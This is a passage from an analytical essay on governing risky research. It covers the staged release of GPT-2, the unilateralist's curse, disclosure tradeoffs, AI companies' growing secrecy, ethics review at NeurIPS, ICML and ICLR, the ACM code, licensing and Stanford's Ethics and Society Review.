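The lack of observed misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that misuse was hard to see. The delay is a less likely explanation, because a full-sized copy had been freely available since August and no obvious wave of abuse had followed. Machine-written spam did become common later, but with much better models. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and even a sincere false alarm may lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

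OpenAI had much less control over its result than the physicists of 1940 had over theirs. It had already described the model and shown that it worked, so its competitors mainly lacked computing time.

### The unilateralist's curse

The Brown students could release their model, and Joliot could publish his results, without anyone else's agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning groups can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If any one group can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

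Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each group would have to reduce its chance of a mistake to about 1%.

Assuming independence makes a large difference. If all ten groups rely on the same flawed safety test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of release stays at 10%. Real groups are only partly independent, since they read the same papers but have different temperaments and interests.

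One remedy is for the groups to compare evidence before any of them acts, as Leahy did with OpenAI. Where they can't, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each group should allow for the possibility that it is the optimistic one. A group that wants to publish should ask why the others haven't. This is good advice if the others have considered publishing and decided against it, but they may not have made the discovery yet. Joliot's team, for example, couldn't have worked out from other people's silence how many competitors it had.

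The groups could also defer to a vote or to an institution that decides for all of them. If release requires a majority of the ten, a dangerous result gets out only if at least six groups make the same mistake, which in this example happens about once in 7,000 cases. Fermi accepted such a vote in March 1939, when two colleagues outvoted him, even though he thought they were wrong.

Giving every group a veto would guard even better against dangerous releases, but it would let the most timid group block useful results. Suppose a result is harmless and useful, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If a single objection is enough to block publication, there is a 65% chance that the result is withheld. Under majority rule, the chance is about 0.2%.

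Under the model, majority decisions are better than either individual freedom or individual vetoes, as long as the groups are usually right and don't share a blind spot. Experts in a young field may well share one. Majorities also can't bind people who never agreed to vote. Szilard's circle could outvote Fermi, but it had no authority over the physicists in Paris.

Joliot's reasons only partly fit the model. He thought a bomb was unlikely, which is the kind of error the model describes, but he also had money and credit to lose by waiting. Better judgement about danger would help with the error, but addressing the losses from waiting needs something like the dated manuscripts that Szilard's friends proposed.

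### When publication helps the defenders

Computer security researchers have long argued about whether to publish software flaws. Many now tell the manufacturer first and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish. Attackers may learn from the published details, but users can protect themselves, and the threat of publication makes manufacturers act.

AI researchers have sometimes taken this as a model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume it will work as well for them. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a defence exists, and how quickly people can adopt that defence.

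A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the harm is proportional to the number of attackers who know a technique multiplied by the share of targets that are unprotected. Before publication, no target is protected.

| Technique | Attackers who know it before publication | Attackers who know it afterwards | Targets protected afterwards | Harm before | Harm afterwards |
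|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 10 | 100 | 95% | 10 | 5 |
| Convincing fake text | 10 | 100 | 20% | 10 | 80 |
| Convincing fake text that most attackers already know how to make | 90 | 100 | 20% | 90 | 80 |

Publishing the software flaw halves the harm, even though ten times as many attackers learn about it, because the manufacturer can send the same fix to every machine. Fake text exploits people's trust, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Publishing a technique for producing it does great damage if the technique is new to most attackers, but slightly reduces the harm if they already have it.

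Shevlane and Dafoe don't conclude that AI researchers should generally publish less. Companies can patch some AI flaws as they would software flaws. If somebody finds a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, for example, the company can often block the phrase within days. But a company can't correct copies of a model that people have downloaded onto their own computers.

Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gives both attackers and defenders more than a paper does. A paper helps only those who have the skill and the computers to repeat the work, whereas using a finished model takes far less of either. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a fake-news generator called Grover and found that the best detector of its articles was Grover itself. This is a reason to share a model with people who build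 detectors, which doesn't require releasing it to everyone.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

AI companies now withhold much of their research. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data, and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, he had written to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI.

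Google published the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, in 2017. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made its internal approval process stricter. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. Some researchers had left, since scientists who can't publish find it hard to build a reputation.

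More systematic evidence also suggests that companies are disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing, testing and the use of their models. The average was 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The 2025 edition used different questions and covered different companies, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

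This secrecy hasn't kept capabilities scarce for long. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published the model's weights and a paper on how it was made. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Whether or not it had, competitors could see from o1 that the approach worked, much as Flerov had inferred from the missing papers that someone thought a bomb was worth building.

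Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best models of any kind, averaged over published tests. The lag may be longer in practice, because an open model may match a closed one on tests but be less reliable in use. Even a year would be much shorter than the four years that secrecy gave British intelligence. The lag may still be long enough to prepare a defence if the developer warns the people who would have to build it.

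Competition has therefore produced more secrecy than caution did, but for a different purpose. A developer worried about rivals sells its model as widely as it can and hides how it was made, whereas one worried about misuse would restrict what people can do with the model and publish what it had learned about the dangers. Competition may also lead developers to hide unflattering results. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had stopped one paper because it compared Google's Gemini model unfavorably with GPT-4, although a person close to the company said that it does publish papers on security flaws.

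Rival companies probably lose least from secrecy, since they can hire each other's engineers and experiment on each other's products. Leading companies can also read everything that open developers publish while revealing little themselves. Szilard described the same advantage in 1939, when he argued that Joliot would have to accept secrecy because "we could know his results and he would not know our results". DeepSeek has not adopted secrecy so far, perhaps because a company that is behind gains more from attention than it loses by sharing.

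Withholding results mainly hurts people outside the industry. Academics can't check a company's claims if they don't know what data it used, and regulators can't easily tell whether a new model is a small improvement or a large one. If Gan is right that immediate publication would slow the race, commercial secrecy may be giving companies another reason to hurry.

Breit's committee could be a model for a compromise in which companies would give sensitive details to a small group of outsiders and publish them once the danger had passed. The physicists accepted this arrangement because it protected their credit and because they feared Hitler more than they feared each other. A company would also want to protect its trade secrets, and there may never be a good time to publish those.

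## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Companies may keep their best methods secret, but university researchers and many company scientists still publish their machine learning work, mainly at conferences. The three leading ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Volunteer reviewers, most of them researchers in the field, score each paper, and the organisers reject most submissions. An accepted paper can help its author get a degree or a job, so authors have good reason to do what reviewers ask.

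In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* that peer reviewers make authors discuss the negative effects their work might have alongside the positive ones. They wanted authors to disclose possible harms and think about how to reduce them. They did not ask reviewers to reject papers because the effects might be bad.

### A compulsory statement

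In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that flagged papers went to ethics advisers only if their technical reviews were strong. Of the 13 papers that met this condition, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets.

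NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so the advisers saw about one in 730. Authors also didn't know how much the broader impact statement mattered. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that on one official page NeurIPS ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while on another it warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

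Many authors concluded that the statement didn't matter. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others found it useful to have to think about broader impact. The survey was small, and because anyone who saw it online could respond, it may have attracted people with strong opinions.

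The statements themselves are better evidence. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words and used words for benefits more often than words for harms. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found that some mentioned only benefits. Other authors said the consequences were hard to discuss because they would depend on how people used the work.

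Some authors did take the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and it did what Hecht and his colleagues had asked. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the statement could not affect the decision to build it. NeurIPS gave the paper one of its three best paper awards that year, and the paper became one of the most influential pieces of capability research of the decade.

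### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement in 2021. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impacts, and introduced a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found such a discussion in only 33% of papers accepted that year. About 90% had at least attempted one the year before, so one year of compulsory statements had evidently not made the practice a habit.

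Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five described one that the authors had put into practice. Authors often passed the responsibility to future research or to practitioners, who they said should take care when using the method. Some argued that their paper only shared the faults of its whole subfield.

NeurIPS's current rules are more detailed. Its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) includes a Code of Ethics that covers pay for research participants, consent, privacy, surveillance and the release of models that people could misuse. NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Authors must complete the checklist but need not write a separate section on broader impacts. The organisers can reject a paper that violates the code, withdraw it after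 publication, or inform the authors' employers.

The checklist asks authors to answer questions about their own work and justify the answers. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI to check whether research is reproducible, includes a completed copy. *ARA* answers yes to the question of whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, and explains in two sentences where it does.

ICML's review form has an optional box for flagging a paper. On the 2026 form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, reviewers can specify the expertise needed, such as privacy, discrimination, research integrity or harmful applications. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but it gave authors a ready-made sentence to use if their paper had nothing unusual to report. ICLR also lets reviewers flag papers, and it encourages authors to add an ethics statement. Unlike ICML,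 it publishes all submissions and their reviews after the decisions, even for rejected papers.

An ethics flag rarely decides whether a paper is accepted. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes a second round of review in which specialists advise the main committee on risks and suggest changes. The main committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and it has rejected them on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violations. The organisers of the 2021 process called it "educational, not prohibitive".

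### Who gets a flag

Ethics review can do little if reviewers flag the wrong papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on ethical conditions and rejected one because its authors could not have fixed the problem in time. For 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer had raised a flag.

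That year NeurIPS also had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced about 0.6 matches on average, so the flags weren't purely random, but when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

The specialists disagreed too. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they split in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names.

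Some researchers object to ethics review partly because experts don't agree about values. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe a camp that thinks scientists should establish facts and let politicians and the public decide what to do with them. On this view, a conference has no legitimate basis for ethical verdicts, and asking for them threatens academic freedom. The opposing camp thinks technical experts can foresee uses of AI that politicians and ordinary citizens can't, and so have a duty to speak up.

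Disagreement alone doesn't show that ethics has no place in peer review, because reviewers also disagree about technical quality. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated from the same two-committee experiment that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS ran its review again. Conferences still judge quality despite this inconsistency. But unreliable flags make it easy for authors to treat an ethical objection as bad luck.

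### What the specialists ask for

Ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to add material to their papers. Liu and colleagues studied the 96 publicly available ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, nearly all of them accepted. Two thirds of the reviews recommended additions, and 6% recommended removing something. All the authors who replied were willing to accept at least some of the advice. The sample leaves out more than 200 rejected papers, whose authors may have been less cooperative.

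A few of the requests concerned the research itself. One reviewer asked authors to stop using a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn. The authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Another reviewer suggested dropping an experiment that predicted whether people in photographs were attractive.

Some ethics reviewers thought a concern should not count against one paper if it applied to a whole line of research. One, reviewing a paper on image-generation systems that could help people make convincing fakes, noted that the danger wasn't particular to this paper and thought it should not prevent acceptance. Another wrote that the researchers behind a single paper should not have to answer for the use of a well-known but questionable dataset.

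Reviewing each paper on its own is fair to authors, who would otherwise be penalized for something everyone does, but it is a poor way to steer capability research, which advances mostly through small contributions. Seven improvements that each cut the cost of training by 10% together cut it by more than half, yet a reviewer would have little reason to object to any one of them. A reviewer who accepts a paper because its own effect is small is excusing its author with an argument close to "if I do not, someone else will".

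### What authors changed after a flag

Most studies of ethics review stop at the conference's decision. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) also followed papers after the decision. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 public reviews, and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The yearly count rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

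The researchers then looked for later versions of those 1,857 papers. Authors often change the title, the summary or the list of co-authors, so the team searched a database of publications for similar titles, names and terms. They read 601 promising pairs by hand and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and sorted the result into one of five categories.

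| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data, model or tests | 5 | 1.1% |

So in 83% of cases, the authors either ignored the concern or only wrote about it differently. Only the other 76 cases (17%) could pass the test of an effective review, because there the authors changed something about how they did the research or released the results. For example, they added safety tests, got approval from an institutional review board, removed information that identified people, or restricted access to data.

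### Leverage that ends with the decision

Nishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to when reviewers have power. During the discussion period, authors reply to the reviews and reviewers can still raise their scores, so authors have a reason to make concessions. After a rejection, the original reviewers have no further say, and the next conference appoints new ones who may never hear of the concern. By then, authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments, so changing the research means redoing much of it.

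The NeurIPS figures allow a rough estimate of how weak the incentive becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that an unresolved concern lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points if a reviewer raises it. In the first review, a reviewer has already raised it, so leaving it unresolved means losing all 20 points. If a new committee has a 13% chance of flagging the paper again, the expected loss is only 2.6 points. An author might spend a month on new experiments to avoid the first loss, but probably not the second.

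To check the explanation, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that did not appear in the later version. In most cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case the reviewer who stressed ethics gave a higher score than the others, so satisfying that reviewer would not have changed the outcome.

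The researchers also invited authors from these 25 papers to be interviewed, and three accepted. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another called review "an editorial process" and said reviewers had great power over "what stories get seen". The third had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. These accounts fit the proposed mechanism, but three interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

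### How far to trust the 17%

The figure could be too high because authors change their methods for many reasons. They might add a safety test, for example, because a technical reviewer asked for more experiments. Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of rejected papers without flags, so they can't say how many of the 76 changes the flags caused.

Two committees seldom flag the same paper, so luck partly determines which papers get a flag. This might let researchers test whether flags have an effect. They could match flagged papers with unflagged ones on the same topic and with similar scores, then compare the share of each group that later added consent forms or safety tests. If the shares were equal, the flags probably had no effect.

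The 17% could also be too low because the researchers could not see projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Many of those authors may have given up for other reasons, published something the search missed, or not yet resubmitted, especially after the 2026 conference. But if one in ten of the 1,411 papers had been dropped over the ethical concern, that would add 141 cases of effective review, nearly twice as many as the study found, and raise the share from 17% to 37%.

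The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted or had not rejected, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers were still watching. Some flags were probably mistaken. The NeurIPS 2022 organisers checked flagged main-track papers and found no apparent ethical issue in at least a quarter of them (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). If the same was true at ICLR, and authors ignored the mistaken flags, about 23% of the papers with a real problem changed.

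Even with these corrections, most flagged projects that reappeared probably kept the disputed methods. Abandoned projects are the largest source of uncertainty, and the obvious way to reduce it would be to interview authors whose papers disappeared.

### Effects that the count misses

Defenders of ethics review can argue that it has its main effects before a paper reaches a reviewer. Authors who know the rules may avoid a withdrawn dataset, or get approval before they run an experiment on people. A well-prepared project never gets flagged, so the better the rules work, the fewer successes will show up in a study of flagged papers.

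The best evidence for this comes from data handling. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged fewer papers in its datasets section in 2023 than in 2022, although submissions there had more than doubled, so the rate of flags fell by more than half. Authors may have become more careful, or reviewers less willing to flag papers, and the figures are not enough to tell which. But rules about data are easy to follow. Authors can check a list of withdrawn datasets to see exactly what to avoid, and they can often use another dataset instead.

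Conference review can also enforce such rules by making acceptance conditional. In 2021, NAACL, a conference on language technology, accepted seven papers subject to ethical conditions. Most of the conditions were about clarifying how the authors had treated human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. Before accepting a paper, NeurIPS organisers check that its authors have followed ethical recommendations only if the organisers made those recommendations a condition of acceptance.

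The broader claim is that the reviews have changed the field's norms. Before 2020, papers rarely mentioned harm. Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential papers and found only two that did. By 2021, a third of accepted NeurIPS papers discussed it. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that such requirements would eventually produce a generation of researchers who chose their projects with the consequences in mind. Researchers who began a doctorate in 2020 finished only recently, so it is too early to rule out that effect.

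Luccioni and colleagues also say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own ethics reviews. If so, the conference had an influence that counting resubmissions would miss. But it can't have been the original cause in every case, because Microsoft's research division had run an ethics review programme since 2013, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). It would also help to know whether these internal reviews have stopped anything.

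Prunkl and colleagues warned that requirements like these could also do harm. A short statement might make authors and readers think that somebody had assessed the risks when nobody had. Researchers might also come to treat ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project. The hurried statements of 2020 suggest that some already did, though nobody has shown that this made them more careless in their research.

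### Earlier reviews and flags that follow a paper

Nishi and colleagues' main proposed remedy is to require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, that reviewers had flagged an earlier version of their paper, and to say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the paper without seeing the earlier review or scores. In the example above, this would restore most of the lost incentive, because a justified concern would almost certainly come up again.

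Carrying ethics concerns over from one conference to the next would make more trouble for authors who had done nothing wrong. If a quarter or more of flags are mistaken, many people would have to defend themselves repeatedly because one reviewer flagged their paper. Conferences could limit the damage by carrying over only those concerns that an ethics specialist had confirmed. They would also need a way to catch authors who didn't disclose earlier concerns. ICLR's public archive would help with papers first submitted there, but NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

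The rule would also have to cover all the major conferences, or authors could take a flagged paper to one without the rule. Srikumar et al. (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, called for such coordination and for more research on what ethics review achieves.

A second proposal is to review projects earlier, by requiring authors to submit a plan before a full paper, while they can still change the data or the experiments. This deals with the cause more directly, and Do and colleagues' interviews suggest it might help, since researchers said no step in a project called for such a discussion. The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. Two ethics reviews for each, at five per reviewer, would take about 8,600 people. In 2022 the conference invited 328 ethics reviewers and 128 agreed.

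Conferences could make reviewing research plans manageable by asking for them only from projects that use personal data, involve human subjects or fall into a few dangerous areas. If these projects made up 4% of submissions, about 345 reviewers would be enough. But many researchers start a project without knowing which conference they will submit it to, and some projects change completely. Universities and funders may be better placed to review plans because they are involved from the beginning.

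Asking earlier doesn't guarantee that researchers will think about larger consequences, either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks in their grant applications. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

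Nishi and colleagues also recommend matching papers with reviewers who know the subject, since authors readily dismiss criticism from reviewers who seem to have misunderstood the work. This would be worth doing even without the other reforms, but the growing number of papers makes it harder every year.

### Research that no conference sees

All of these remedies depend on authors wanting a conference to accept their paper. In 2020, industry authors wrote 6% of accepted NeurIPS papers on their own and co-wrote another 32% with authors outside industry. But each company decides which results to submit, and the most capable models now come almost entirely from companies that increasingly withhold their methods. OpenAI itself published its GPT-4 report, so no conference reviewer could require changes before publication.

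If a conference rejected a paper on a new frontier model, its authors would lose some prestige, but the company could still sell the model. People might still be able to read the paper, since NeurIPS provides a template for authors who post their papers online. Ethics review therefore has the most influence over people who need publications, such as doctoral students, and the least over executives who decide whether to train a larger model.

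Conferences could still influence frontier work indirectly, because companies use ideas from published papers and hire the people who wrote them. In principle, NeurIPS could refuse other kinds of capability research, as it already refuses papers meant mainly to make weapons more lethal, but it would first have to recognise which papers are dangerous. In 2017 the conference accepted Google's paper on the Transformer, which presented the design mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A careful ethics reviewer might have asked about biased translations, but would have had little reason to foresee what companies would build with the design.

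## Professional codes and ethics boards

Conference reviewers see a project when most of the work is done. Professional codes can influence researchers earlier by setting standards of conduct for any project, and ethics boards can do so by reviewing a project before it starts. Their effect depends largely on the consequences for people who ignore them.

### A code for computing

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under the code, members should contribute to society, avoid harm and respect privacy. They should also take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it.

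A strict reading of that clause could delay many AI products. But a company can answer that it reassesses its models constantly, and the code has no rule for who decides whether that is enough. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't need membership to write software.

The ACM says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered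 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted less when their software detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write software that evades tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

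The study doesn't show that the code has no effect, because it was too small to detect a modest one. If half of the professionals would choose a given answer without the code, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the code shifted at least about 27 answers in every 100. It would probably have missed a change of one decision in ten, which would still be a worthwhile effect for a page of text. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder.

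The participants were only saying what they would do, and choosing the ethical option in a questionnaire carries no risk. A code that can't change those answers seems unlikely to change behaviour under pressure from a deadline and a manager. But an employee can cite a code when refusing an order, a benefit that a private questionnaire can't measure. The dilemmas also concerned matters such as customers' data and copied code, not whether to build a more capable AI system. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who co-wrote the study, told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

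In the study, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. People may learn more from a memorable scandal than from a rule, although students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with. The professionals had not learned much from the code before the experiment, since only 39 of the 105 knew that the ACM had one.

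### Codes backed by a licence

Doctors and some engineers can lose the right to practise. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

A licensing board can sometimes stop an activity that the government wants to continue. North Carolina law required a doctor to attend executions. In January 2007 the state's medical board warned that it would discipline any doctor who took an active part. Executions stopped, partly because prison officials said they couldn't find a doctor willing to do the job. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board had exceeded its powers.

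The threat worked because the state couldn't hire someone without a licence. Licensing therefore weakens the excuse that somebody else will do the work, since everyone allowed to do it faces the same penalty. A Chinese court relied on a similar rule to jail He Jiankui for editing embryos.

Licensing has not had much success in computing. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. A national licensing exam began in 2013, and only 81 people had taken it when the examiners decided to drop it.

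AI researchers would be harder to license than structural engineers, because their field has no agreed body of safe practice for examiners to test. Licensing boards also mostly judge how a professional treats a patient or designs a structure, and rarely consider whether a new kind of treatment or building should exist.

### Why ethics committees see little AI research

American institutional review boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule now govern the boards, which protect the people researchers study.

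Most AI research does not count as human subjects research. According to Simmons University's *Key Changes in the Revised Common Rule* (2019), a human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Someone who trains a language model on public web pages is usually studying the model, so many ethics boards conclude that the project has no human subjects. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, observes that machine learning projects usually get ethics board review only if they involve human subjects or people who label data.

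Even a project that reaches a board gets a narrow review. The Common Rule, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes it, says boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could therefore ask whether the people in a face recognition study had consented to having their pictures taken, but could not object that a police state might use the finished system.

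One argument for this restriction is that without it, a board could block a study of prisons or welfare because its members disliked the reforms it might support. The regulation gives such effects on public policy as its example of what to ignore. Almost any research could also contribute to some distant harm. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, from the health department's advisory committee on research ethics (SACHRP), recommends a modest extension of review, in which boards would try to minimise risks to anyone the research endangers, including people who aren't subjects. That could cover a pedestrian near an experimental self-driving car, but it would do little about a language model that people misuse years later.

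The Common Rule also mainly covers research that the federal government funds or conducts. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect what they wrote themselves. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Cornell University, whose ethics board decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern about consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

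### Holding back the grant

In 2020 Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review, a board that considers the effects on society that ordinary review boards ignore. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who helped to design and run it, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives the board its power by withholding grants until researchers have completed the review.

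Applicants write a statement of a page or more about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The board can approve a project, ask the researchers to respond, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

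In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for responses from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported them all. Panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 small projects, but much less often suggested specific ways to reduce a risk.

The responses varied in how much they changed the projects. The panel asked a team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, which affects what it builds. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, and the panel asked which features would guard against oppressive employers. That team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, which mainly adds text.

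A third team was developing AI to interpret overhead images of the Earth. The team argued that authoritarian governments already had the resources to build surveillance tools like this, so the project added little danger. The panel noted that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without requiring a reply.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects. Of the 23 who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. Because so few replied, the Stanford University page gives a range of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the projects whose researchers didn't reply, the share of all 35 would be about 38%.

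Interviews with 16 of the researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four could name a specific change they had made, including one studying buildings and well-being who had made privacy the main research question. Six expected the review to influence their projects later. The other six reported no change, and one of them said the advice on data came too late because the team had already collected its data.

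Four out of 16 is 25%, somewhat more than the 17% of resubmitted papers in which Nishi and colleagues found a change to methods or procedures after an ethics flag. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the first is self-reported and the second is based on what a reader could see in the papers. Some of the Stanford researchers had also applied partly because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The interviews suggest why asking early could help. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want the board to catch it out, so the review had an effect before any panel member had read the proposal.

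By November 2024 the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures show what people worried about, but not how many projects changed or whether any harm was avoided. No independent evaluation of the board's results seems to have appeared since the first study. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the review for proposals due in August 2026.

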